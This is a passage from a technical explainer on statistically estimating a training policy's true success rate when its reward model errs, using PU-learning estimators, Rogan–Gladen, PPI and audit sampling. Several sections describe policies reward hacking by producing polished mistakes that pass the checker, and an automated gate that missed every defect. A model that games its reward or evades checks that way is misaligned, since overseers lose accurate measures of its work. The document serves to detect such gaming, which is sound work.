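| 0.50 | 90% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 4% | 0.40 | 1.26 |

The method picks the threshold of 0.80, which gives an estimate of 0.42. The ratio at 0.95 happens to be exactly right, but it depends on only 100 references and 40 rollouts, and another sample could give a very different ratio. At 0.50 the sample is large, but a fifth of the bad rollouts are above the threshold and inflate the ratio.

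Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the true share if some threshold has a fixed fraction of the references above it and no bad rollouts. The classifier can be poor below that threshold. This makes the method useful for tracking, because a developer needs to recognise only one clear-cut group of successes. If a few bad rollouts score above the threshold, the ratio is too high by (1 − s) times the fraction of bad rollouts above it, divided by the fraction of references above it. In the example, about 1.7% of the bad rollouts score above 0.80, which adds 0.017.

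The classifier learns to separate references from rollouts, so if it trains for too long, it memorises the good rollouts and gives them low scores, which can spoil the estimate. To deal with this, Garg and colleagues estimate the share of good rollouts after some initial training, discard that fraction of the rollouts, starting with those that look most like references, and train the classifier for another pass on what remains. They then repeat these steps, updating the estimate each time, but the dataset is fixed, so the true share never changes.

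They tested both versions on data with a true share of 0.5. In estimating the proportion of positive film reviews, best bin estimation had an average error of 0.011 and the alternating method 0.008. Telling dogs from cats in photographs was harder, with errors of 0.176 and 0.078 for the same type of network. The errors for plain best bin estimation are also optimistic, because the experimenters used the true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. Spotting a subtle error in a long solution is probably more like classifying the animal photographs than the film reviews, and an error of 0.08 could hide a real change in the success rate.

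### When bad rollouts resemble the references

If irreducibility fails, these estimators still report the largest possible share, which is now too high. Yao and colleagues give the size of the error:

estimate = s + (1 − s) × b

Here b is the largest fraction of the bad rollouts that has the same distribution as the reference successes. Suppose the geometry policy succeeds on 20% of attempts and half of its bad rollouts look like reference successes, so b = 0.5. Then the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times the true rate.

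Of 1,000 rollouts, 200 are good, 400 are polished mistakes and 400 are muddles. The good rollouts and the polished mistakes each split equally between the two methods, so 300 rollouts use coordinates and 300 use angles. Both ratios are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A policy with 600 good rollouts and 400 muddles would produce the same sample, so no method that uses only the references and the rollouts can tell the two policies apart. The first policy corresponds to story B from the previous section, and the second to story A.

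If s stays at 0.2 while b grows from 0 to 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 even though the policy has not improved. Training can increase b in this way by rewarding mistakes that look like successes. If b stays at 0.5 while s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which is only half of the true change.

This error occurs only if the bad rollouts resemble every kind of reference. If all 400 polished mistakes used coordinates, there would be 500 coordinate solutions and 100 angle solutions. The ratios would be 1.0 and 0.2, and the estimate would be correct.

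Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the error by regrouping. In the theoretical version, they move a small group of bad rollouts to the reference side, chosen so that the remaining bad rollouts no longer resemble the full range of references. Irreducibility then holds for the new problem, but the moved rollouts introduce a small error. Since nobody knows which rollouts are bad, in the practical version they copy the 10% of all rollouts that look most like references into the reference set and run an existing estimator.

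On nine real datasets, regrouping lowered the average error of all five estimators tested, but not by much, with the largest drop being from 0.146 to 0.121. Zhu and colleagues later proved that an idealised form of the practical version of regrouping always lowers the estimate. This helps when the estimate is too high, but makes it too low when irreducibility holds.

The paper's own method, subsampling, also needs an upper limit on the probability that a rollout of a given kind is good. It keeps each rollout of that kind with a probability equal to the limit and discards the rest. It then runs an existing estimator on what is left and multiplies the estimate by the fraction of rollouts kept.

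In the geometry example, a developer might check some of the coordinate solutions and find that one in three is right. Subsampling would then keep 100 of the 300 coordinate solutions and all the other rollouts, leaving 800. Coordinate solutions would make up 12.5% of the remaining rollouts and 50% of the references, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio for angles would be 0.75. Multiplying the smaller ratio by the fraction of rollouts kept gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the true success rate.

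The developer didn't have to check any angle solutions. Even if the developer knew only a looser limit, that at most half of the coordinate solutions are right, the same steps would give 0.3, which is still much better than 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on ten test problems that violated irreducibility, with true shares from 0.1 to 0.75. These are the average errors across the ten problems for each of the four estimators they started from:

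| Estimator | Original | With regrouping | With subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Elkan–Noto | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Kernel method (KM) | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| TIcE | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.041 |

Subsampling was best for every estimator, while regrouping made two of them worse. But only subsampling had the additional information, which gave it an advantage. Most of the test problems were also milder than the geometry example. Zhu and colleagues built them by relabelling 10% or 20% of a dataset's positive examples as negative, whereas in the geometry example the lookalikes outnumber the real successes two to one.

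For a reward model, the additional information would probably come from checking rollouts. A developer who can check a random sample of all rollouts can estimate the success rate without MPE. Subsampling is more useful when an expert or a program can check only one kind of solution reliably.

### When the policy abandons a method

Estimates can also be far too low. Suppose the geometry policy's success rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the policy now mostly uses coordinates. Of 1,000 rollouts, 590 are correct coordinate solutions, 10 are correct angle solutions, and 400 are muddled and incorrect. Angle solutions make up 1% of the rollouts but still half of the references, a ratio of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The MPE estimate of the success rate is therefore 2%, and it would be zero if the policy stopped using angles.

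This estimate would fall from 0.40 to 0.02 during a successful training run, so a developer watching it might recalibrate a reward model that was working well.

The estimate fails because the references no longer represent the policy's good rollouts. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) call the necessary assumption "selected completely at random": the known positives must be a random sample of all positives. If bad rollouts never resemble the references, then:

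estimate = s × minimum of (share of good rollouts of a given kind / share of references of that kind)

The shares add up to 1 on both sides, so the smallest ratio can't be more than 1, and any difference in the mix of methods lowers the estimate. Suppose the references are textbook solutions and 80% of them are very clear, but only 40% of the policy's good rollouts are. With a true success rate of 0.6, very clear solutions make up 24% of rollouts, and the estimate is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3.

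A similar error occurs when the policy learns a new solution method. If it keeps its 200 coordinate and 200 angle solutions and learns to solve another 200 problems with vectors, the success rate rises to 0.6, but the estimate stays at 0.4 because no reference solution uses vectors.

Best bin estimation gives some protection when the abandoned method was rare, but none when it was common. If only 2% of the references used angles, the margin for that group would be 0.086 / 0.02, or 4.3, and best bin estimation would choose a different threshold. The classifier makes the problem worse, because it can easily separate references from rollouts using a method that appears only in the references.

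The same problem arises if people wrote the references. A classifier could recognise human prose and give high scores only to the references, pushing the estimate towards zero however good the policy was. Xu and Denil deliberately created a similar mismatch by changing the shapes of the background objects between the demonstrations and the policy's environment. Their method still worked well, but it used a fixed s. An estimator of s trained on the same images could have used the shapes to separate the demonstrations from the policy's rollouts completely.

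Errors among the references raise the estimate instead. In the original geometry example, if a tenth of the references were really muddles, angle solutions would make up 45% of the references instead of 50%, and the estimate would rise from 0.40 to 0.44. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture because they can contain such errors.

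A developer can look for an abandoned method by reading the references above the chosen threshold. If they all use a method that has disappeared from the rollouts, the fall in the estimate is weak evidence that the success rate fell. The developer can fix this by replacing old references with recent rollouts that someone has checked. These come from the policy, so they match its style and include its new methods, but they have to be a fair sample of its successes. If the developer keeps only the rollouts that are easiest to verify, the new references will over-represent clear solutions, just as the textbook ones did.

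## Correcting the reward model's pass rate with measured error rates

A developer can also estimate the success rate from the reward model's own pass rate if someone has measured how often the reward model errs. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen people for a disease with an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen set out the usual correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

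### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The pass rate equals TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s), which rearranges to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s. Solving for the success rate gives:

s = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A policy that never succeeded would still have a pass rate equal to FPR, so the formula first subtracts FPR. Each percentage point of success rate raises the pass rate by only J points, so the formula then divides by J. For the 1,000 rollouts in the first section, the estimated success rate is (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40.

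Without the correction, the pass rate is higher than the success rate when success is rare and lower when it is common. With these error rates, the two are equal only at a success rate of 0.67. The pass rate also changes less than the success rate does. If the success rate rose from 0.40 to 0.50, the pass rate would rise only from 0.48 to 0.55.

In practice, TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the estimator to language-model judges and derived its approximate variance. Writing p for the pass rate:

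variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of unlabelled rollouts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled good and bad rollouts. The three terms in the bracket come from sampling error in the pass rate, the TPR and the FPR. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, because with a weak reward model, a large change in the success rate changes the pass rate only slightly.

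The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for a true success rate of 0.40, with 1,000 unlabelled rollouts, 100 rollouts labelled good and 100 labelled bad. TPR equals 1 − FPR in each row.

| J | TPR | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 ± 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 ± 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 ± 0.38 |

When J is 0.2, the interval for the success rate runs from 0.02 to 0.78. More unlabelled rollouts would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

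Lee and colleagues checked their intervals by simulating a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. With 1,000 unlabelled outputs and 200 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate about 95% of the time at all 21 success rates tested. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it.

A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the reward model and count how many of 200 random rollouts are good. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than this simple count. If the two kinds of error are equally common, J must be above about 0.71, even with unlimited unlabelled rollouts. At a J of 0.8, the correction is better only for success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers,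 but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

For most current judges, then, the correction is an inefficient use of labels when evaluating a single policy. It is attractive for tracking because a developer might measure TPR and FPR once and apply them at every later checkpoint, but this works only while those rates stay the same.

### Label-shift estimators

Machine-learning researchers derived the same estimator in a different way. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier that flags pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays in August and 5% in January. If pneumonia and healthy lungs each look the same on X-rays in both months, the classifier's error rates measured in August are enough to work out the true pneumonia rate in January.

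Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, tabulates how often the classifier assigns each label to examples of each true kind. It then finds the mix of true kinds that would produce the labels observed in the new data. With two kinds, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version of the method in 1966. The method also works for a reward model that grades from 1 to 5. The scores need not be calibrated, but the table must be invertible, which for two kinds means that J cannot be zero.

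Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, used the scores themselves instead of accept-or-reject decisions. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models with missing information. It requires scores that were accurate probabilities at some known success rate:

1. Take the old success rate as the first guess.
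2. Adjust each rollout's score to fit the guess. To do this, convert the score to odds, multiply by the odds of the guess divided by the odds of the old rate, and convert back.
3. Average the adjusted scores to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a reward model gives every rollout a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and these scores were accurate when half of all rollouts were good. Now only 32% of rollouts score 0.8. EM's estimate of the share of good rollouts starts at 0.50, then falls to 0.39, 0.32, 0.28 and eventually 0.20. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the same answer here. A threshold between the two scores has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, so the estimate is (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.20. With finer scores, EM can do better because it distinguishes a near-certain success from a marginal one. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) classes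 EM as a form of maximum likelihood and black-box shift estimation as matching averages.

The example also shows that the plain average of a reward model's scores is a bad estimate, because it is only EM's second guess and is still far from the answer. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gave an inflated average score on hard problems. EM would have lowered that average, but it would have reached the true rate only if the judge were as accurate on those problems as on its calibration set.

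Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the older table-based method on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the table method 18.1%. When it was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the table method 80.9%. EM was closer at all nine shares tested, but both methods pulled extreme values towards the middle. The table came from the network's training data, on which networks usually appear more accurate than they are. Overstating J pulls estimates towards the middle in the same way, so a developer should measure TPR and FPR on examples that the reward model has not trained on.

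EM and black-box shift estimation both assume label shift, meaning that the proportion of good rollouts can change but the distribution of scores within good and bad rollouts stays the same. Finer scores reduce sampling error, but they don't correct the error introduced when a policy's bad rollouts become more convincing, because that breaks the assumption.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does without TPR and FPR. The developer labels a small random sample of the current policy's rollouts, measures how far the pass rate in that sample is from the truth, and applies the difference to the pass rate over all rollouts:

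s = pass rate, all rollouts + (success rate, labelled sample − pass rate, labelled sample)

Suppose the reward model accepts 48% of 10,000 rollouts. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 94 (47%), and a person finds that 78 (39%) are good. The reward model's pass rate is 8 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 rollouts is 48% − 8% = 40%.

This is unbiased however bad the reward model is. But an inaccurate reward model adds noise, and the interval can become wider than one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning parameter, λ, that sets how much weight the reward model gets:

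s = success rate, labelled sample + λ × (pass rate, all rollouts − pass rate, labelled sample)

The estimate uses only the labels when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The method sets λ to minimise the variance. When unlabelled rollouts greatly outnumber labelled ones, the best λ is close to s(1 − s) × J / [p(1 − p)], which shrinks towards zero as the reward model gets worse.

The formulas allow a direct comparison. These are approximate 95% margins for 10,000 rollouts and a random 200 labels, first for the example above and then for story B, in which the policy succeeds 20% of the time and half of its bad rollouts pass:

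| Method | Example above (J = 0.7) | Story B (J = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ± 0.068 | ± 0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.073 | ± 0.164 |
| PPI | ± 0.055 | ± 0.073 |
| PPI++ | ± 0.050 | ± 0.053 |

In story B, ordinary PPI does worse than ignoring the reward model, and PPI++ does barely better. At the higher J, PPI++ narrows the interval by about a quarter, which would otherwise take about 370 labels.

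### Comparisons on language-model judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering holds generally in large samples. PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve with accept-or-reject verdicts, and fitting s, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood matches it. Ordinary PPI has a larger variance and Rogan–Gladen the largest, unless the judge is perfect.

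They then simulated datasets of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 labels. When J was 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because it divides by a noisy estimate of J.

For a test on real data, Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 human votes on each of three match-ups from Chatbot Arena and tried to recover Claude Opus 4's win rate from a random 10% of them. Two language models served as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits:

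| Method | Interval width | How often the interval held the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | somewhat above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate because they covered nearly every possible rate. Intervals from the raw judge verdicts never contained it in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. The winning methods are less impressive than they look, because about 45 human votes alone give an interval about 0.25 wide by the standard formula, so judges this weak seem to have contributed nothing.

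Lee and colleagues had better results with Rogan–Gladen on older Chatbot Arena data. Their 95% intervals for six models were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. They recommend the estimator despite its larger variance because it stays unbiased when the success rate changes after the labelling. In their simulation, the true success rate was 50%, while the share of successes in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen recovered the true rate throughout, but PPI was biased whenever that share differed from 50%.

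The two recommendations are compatible because Chen and colleagues assume that the labeled outputs are a random sample of those being judged. A developer with fresh labels should therefore prefer PPI++, while the argument for Rogan–Gladen applies when only old labels are available.

### Reusing old error rates

Suppose a developer labels rollouts at the start of training, when the success rate is 0.20 and the pass rate 0.26, and later sees a pass rate of 0.58. In story A, the policy has really improved, and in story B it has only learned to make more polished mistakes. Ignoring sampling error, the methods give:

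| Method | Labels | Story A (truth 0.60) | Story B (truth 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Old | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPI | Old | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PPI++ | Old | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Any of the three | Fresh | 0.60 | 0.20 |

No method can distinguish the two stories using old labels, because the only new information is the pass rate, which is the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly right in story A but off by a factor of three in story B. Fresh labels make it possible to tell them apart. In story B, 20% of the labelled rollouts are good but 58% pass, so PPI subtracts 38 points from the pass rate.

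Fiedler (2026) proved in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that, under the Rogan–Gladen assumption, PPI++ can be made to work with old labels only by setting λ to 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. In story A, this gives 0.20 + (0.58 − 0.26) / 0.8 = 0.60. When J is small, old labels therefore need a large λ, while the most precise estimate from fresh labels uses a small one.

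When the error rates have changed, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is off by:

error = [s × change in TPR + (1 − s) × change in FPR] / old J

For story B, this is 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.4. A rise in FPR is most harmful when success is rare, as it often is early in training. The formula does not depend on the number of rollouts, so collecting more of them narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

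Fiedler found errors of this kind when using one set of error rates for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimates put Gemma 33 points behind under one judge and 22 under another, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated the gap about threefold.

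Fiedler suggests comparing J across models before sharing error rates, and taking a clear difference as a reason not to share them. The biology results would have failed this test, but the mathematics results would have passed because the differences in J were small enough to be chance. Yet the Rogan–Gladen correction gave Qwen leads of 9 and 6 points in mathematics, with intervals that excluded zero, when the models were practically tied. Two checkpoints of one policy may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a developer tracking training is also looking for small changes, and a small drift in the error rates can produce an apparent one.

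A developer can test old error rates by labeling a few new rollouts. Of 50 random rollouts in story B, about 40 would be bad. About 20 of those would pass, compared with the 4 expected from the old FPR of 0.10. If the FPR had risen only to 0.15, just 2 more bad rollouts would pass than expected. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the rise would still inflate the estimate by 5 points. Old rates are safest when the checker is a program whose flaws the policy is not learning to exploit, as in Zhang's Python experiments, and the mix of problems has stayed the same.

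A compromise is to use the labelled sample to set ranges for TPR and FPR instead of exact values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fitted s, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood, keeping TPR and FPR within those ranges. In tests that included estimating how often a model wrote unsafe text, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying the method separately to outputs grouped by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when labels were scarce.

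Shen and colleagues took their ranges for TPR and FPR from labels on the same model's outputs. Ranges from an earlier checkpoint would require fewer new labels but could exclude the current error rates. Shen and colleagues also proved that fixing TPR and FPR at wrong values leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. Fixing them can reduce noise enough to outweigh a small bias when there are few labels, but not when there are many.

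### When the pass rate never moves

All of these corrections need a pass rate that changes with quality. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a commercial system whose pass rate did not. An AI agent took orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automated gate decided whether each test conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Typical faults included phantom items in the cart and orders that went wrong at the confirmation step.

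Zhang and colleagues tried the Rogan–Gladen estimator on the defect rate. Since the gate flagged no defects, the estimate was zero, or negative if the gate could ever raise a false alarm. For the success rate, the formula gives 0 / 0, because the gate accepted every conversation, good or bad, so TPR and FPR were both 1 and J was 0. PPI still works here, but only because it reduces to the success rate in the labelled sample.

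The language-model judge inside the system had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes described faults in the cart or in order confirmation. The scoring scheme had no category for such faults, so 113 of them were labelled as "brand voice" problems. The judge's scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

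A pass rate stuck at 100% is therefore a reason to check how the verdict is produced before paying for labels. Here, PPI++ could have used the presence or absence of a bug note instead of the gate's verdict, because it needs only a signal correlated with success.

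## Choosing which rollouts to audit and how many

Fresh labels come from spot audits of the policy's current rollouts. An audit doesn't need reference successes or old error rates, but every label takes time or money, and the choice of rollouts determines what the developer can learn from the labels.

### Accepted, rejected and all rollouts

A random sample of all rollouts estimates the success rate directly. A sample of accepted rollouts estimates precision, and a sample of rejected ones estimates how many good rollouts the reward model missed. Among the 1,000 rollouts in the first section, 40 of the 520 rejected ones (7.7%) are good.

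A developer worried about hacks may want to audit only accepted rollouts. In the example, where the pass rate is 48% and precision is 75%, the developer would learn that 36% of all rollouts are both good and accepted. The success rate could still be anywhere from 36%, if all the rejected rollouts are bad, to 88%, if they are all good. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, most often because the checker had mishandled language, formatting or notation. If the same share of rejected rollouts were good in the example, the success rate would be 56%.

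Auditing both groups settles the matter:

success rate = pass rate × precision + (1 − pass rate) × share of rejected rollouts that are good

Pooling the labels without weighting them gives wrong answers. Suppose the developer audits all 480 accepted rollouts and a random 52 of the 520 rejected ones, finding 360 good rollouts in the accepted group and 4 in the rejected group. The pooled labels give a success rate of 68%, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 71%. Counting each audited rejected rollout ten times gives the true values of 40%, 90% and 20%.

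Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated it for algorithms that search health records for patients with a disease. Estimated precision was exactly right because reviewers checked every flagged patient. Several other measures were badly off until the analysis accounted for how reviewers had sampled the unflagged patients.

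The developer should also choose the acceptance rule before looking at any labels. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves limits on how much a filter has missed, based on random audits of what it excluded. The proof doesn't hold if someone chooses the filter after seeing the audit results. A developer who uses an audit to pick a new threshold therefore needs new labels to measure errors at that threshold.

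### How many audits

For a random sample of n rollouts with success rate s, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With 200 audits and a success rate of 0.6, the margin is ±6.8 percentage points. Halving it to ±3.4 points takes four times as many audits, or 800.

For rare failures, the number of audits depends on the acceptable chance of missing the failure entirely. If a failure occurs in 1% of rollouts, the chance of missing it in n audits is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the failure is a hack, the developer can sample only accepted rollouts, since every hack is among them. With a pass rate of 48%, a hack found in 1% of all rollouts makes up 2.1% of accepted ones, and 143 audits are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

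Seeing a failure once is much easier than measuring how often it happens. Estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 audits.

When n random audits find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 200 clean audits, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. In a training run with 25,600 rollouts, that would be 384 failures, which may be enough for the policy to learn from.

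### Stratifying by reward score

A random sample can by chance include too many high-scoring rollouts. The developer can prevent this by sorting rollouts into bands by reward score, sampling within each band, and weighting each band's result by its size:

s = sum over bands of (band's share of rollouts × share of its audited rollouts that are good)

The simplest plan is proportional allocation, where a band with half of the rollouts gets half of the audits. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more audits to bands with mixed results. If g is the share of good rollouts in a band, its number of audits is proportional to:

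band's share of rollouts × √(g(1 − g))

Here is an invented example with 200 audits and an overall success rate of 40%:

| Score band | Share of rollouts | Good | Proportional audits | Neyman audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 6% | 100 | 77 |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 40 | 65 |
| High | 30% | 90% | 60 | 58 |

The margin is ±6.8 points without bands, ±4.5 with proportional allocation and ±4.3 with Neyman allocation, so most of the gain comes from using bands at all.

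Neyman allocation also requires a guess at g before the audit. Suppose the developer trusts the scores too much and assumes that 1% of the low band and 99% of the high band are good. The formula then assigns 55, 111 and 34 audits to the three bands, and the margin is ±4.7 points, slightly wider than with proportional allocation.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same pattern in real data. They used three sets of human preferences between model answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the human labels and revealed only those each method selected. Unequal allocation gave larger gains in some datasets but increased the error where scores were confident but human verdicts were mixed. Once they had sorted outputs into ten score bands, using the scores again to correct the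 estimate, as PPI does, reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in the main comparisons.

They recommend starting with proportional allocation. A developer could instead audit a small pilot sample and use it to set the later quotas, but this can bias the estimate. If a pilot of ten rollouts from the low band happens to contain no good ones, the low band gets no more audits under the formula, and its estimate stays at zero. A version that reduced the pilot's influence did better than quotas based only on scores for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in just one of eight preference comparisons. For the 19 systems, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

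Auditing the same number of rollouts in every band can give a less accurate estimate than a plain random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 200 labels, with answers grouped into bands by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional allocation, 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation and 4.56 with equal allocation. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because it used many labels on bands that contained few answers.

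### Auditing suspicious rollouts

Developers often audit the rollouts that look most suspicious. This is a good way to find hacks but a bad way to estimate the success rate, unless the developer knows how likely each rollout was to be audited.

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 rollouts as suspicious, and 40 of the flagged rollouts and 360 of the 800 unflagged ones are good. The developer audits a random 100 flagged rollouts and a random 40 unflagged ones, and finds 20 good rollouts in the first group and 18 in the second. The raw success rate in the audit is 38 of 140, or 27%, but the true rate across all 1,000 rollouts is 40%.

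The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each good rollout by its probability of selection:

s = (1/N) × sum over audited good rollouts of (1 / probability of selection)

N is the total number of rollouts, here 1,000. A flagged rollout had a 0.5 probability of being audited and an unflagged one 0.05, so the estimate is (20/0.5 + 18/0.05) / 1,000 = 0.40. If the developer had audited only flagged rollouts, the unflagged ones would have had a probability of zero, and no weighting could have recovered the true value.

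The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±12 points, compared with ±8 for 140 audits chosen at random, because each unflagged audit represents 20 rollouts. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that very small selection probabilities make such corrections unstable. It also lists as an open question how to estimate the probabilities when experts choose the cases.

Ignoring how outputs were selected for audit can cause large errors in estimated quality. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the true average quality is 0.5 and the auditor checks every output that scores above 0.5 but very few of the rest. The average quality among audited outputs approaches 0.75 if the score tracks quality and 0.25 if the score falls as quality rises.

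Labelling more rollouts doesn't remove the bias that comes from sampling some kinds of rollout more often than others and analysing the sample as if it were random. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on conversations in which people had rated every reply from a language model. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of the others and ignored the difference in their analysis. The bias stayed as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. PPI has the same problem, because the labelled sample misrepresents the scorer's errors.

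When the selection probabilities are unknown, the data may support only a range of estimates. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) addresses this problem using a basketball league's published reviews of its referees, and gives bounds that depend on how complete the league's list of missed fouls is. It also suggests that it would be better to run random audits alongside the targeted ones. For a reward model, the targeted audits would be used to find hacks and the random audits to estimate the success rate.

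### Active selection

Active selection chooses audit probabilities to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the estimate combines audits with the reward model's scores, the best probability for a rollout is proportional to the expected size of the score's error:

probability of audit ∝ √(expected value of (label − score)²)

Each audited rollout is labeled 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. If the scores are accurate probabilities that a rollout is good, the standard deviation of the label at a given score is √(score × (1 − score)). When the audit rate is proportional to this standard deviation, a rollout scored 0.5 gets audited about five times as often as one scored 0.99.

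Bad guesses about where the errors are do not bias the estimate if the developer records each rollout's audit probability and weights audited rollouts by its inverse. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, notes that a poor uncertainty score reduces only efficiency. With reward models, though, that loss could be large. A successful hack may score 0.99, so active selection would seldom audit it. If the audit probability at that score is 2%, each hack found stands for 50 rollouts, and finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate noticeably.

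*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) mixes an active selection rule with uniform sampling, in a way designed never to do worse than either alone. But uniform sampling is a weak baseline. When Liu and colleagues adapted this method to their 19 question-answering systems, it beat its uniform counterpart for 18 systems but beat proportional sampling within score bands for only four. A developer can therefore start with proportional sampling within score bands and add active selection only if a trial shows that it helps.

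### Several rollouts from one prompt

The margins so far assume that each audit provides independent information. But rollouts in a GRPO group share a prompt, and if the reward model scores one wrongly, it often scores others wrongly for the same reason.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53. The design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is:

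design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation

For groups of eight, this is 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. A developer who audits 100 whole groups gets 800 labels, but they provide only as much information about the error rate as 170 independent audits. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the margin of error is ±4.5 points, compared with ±2.1 for 800 independent audits.

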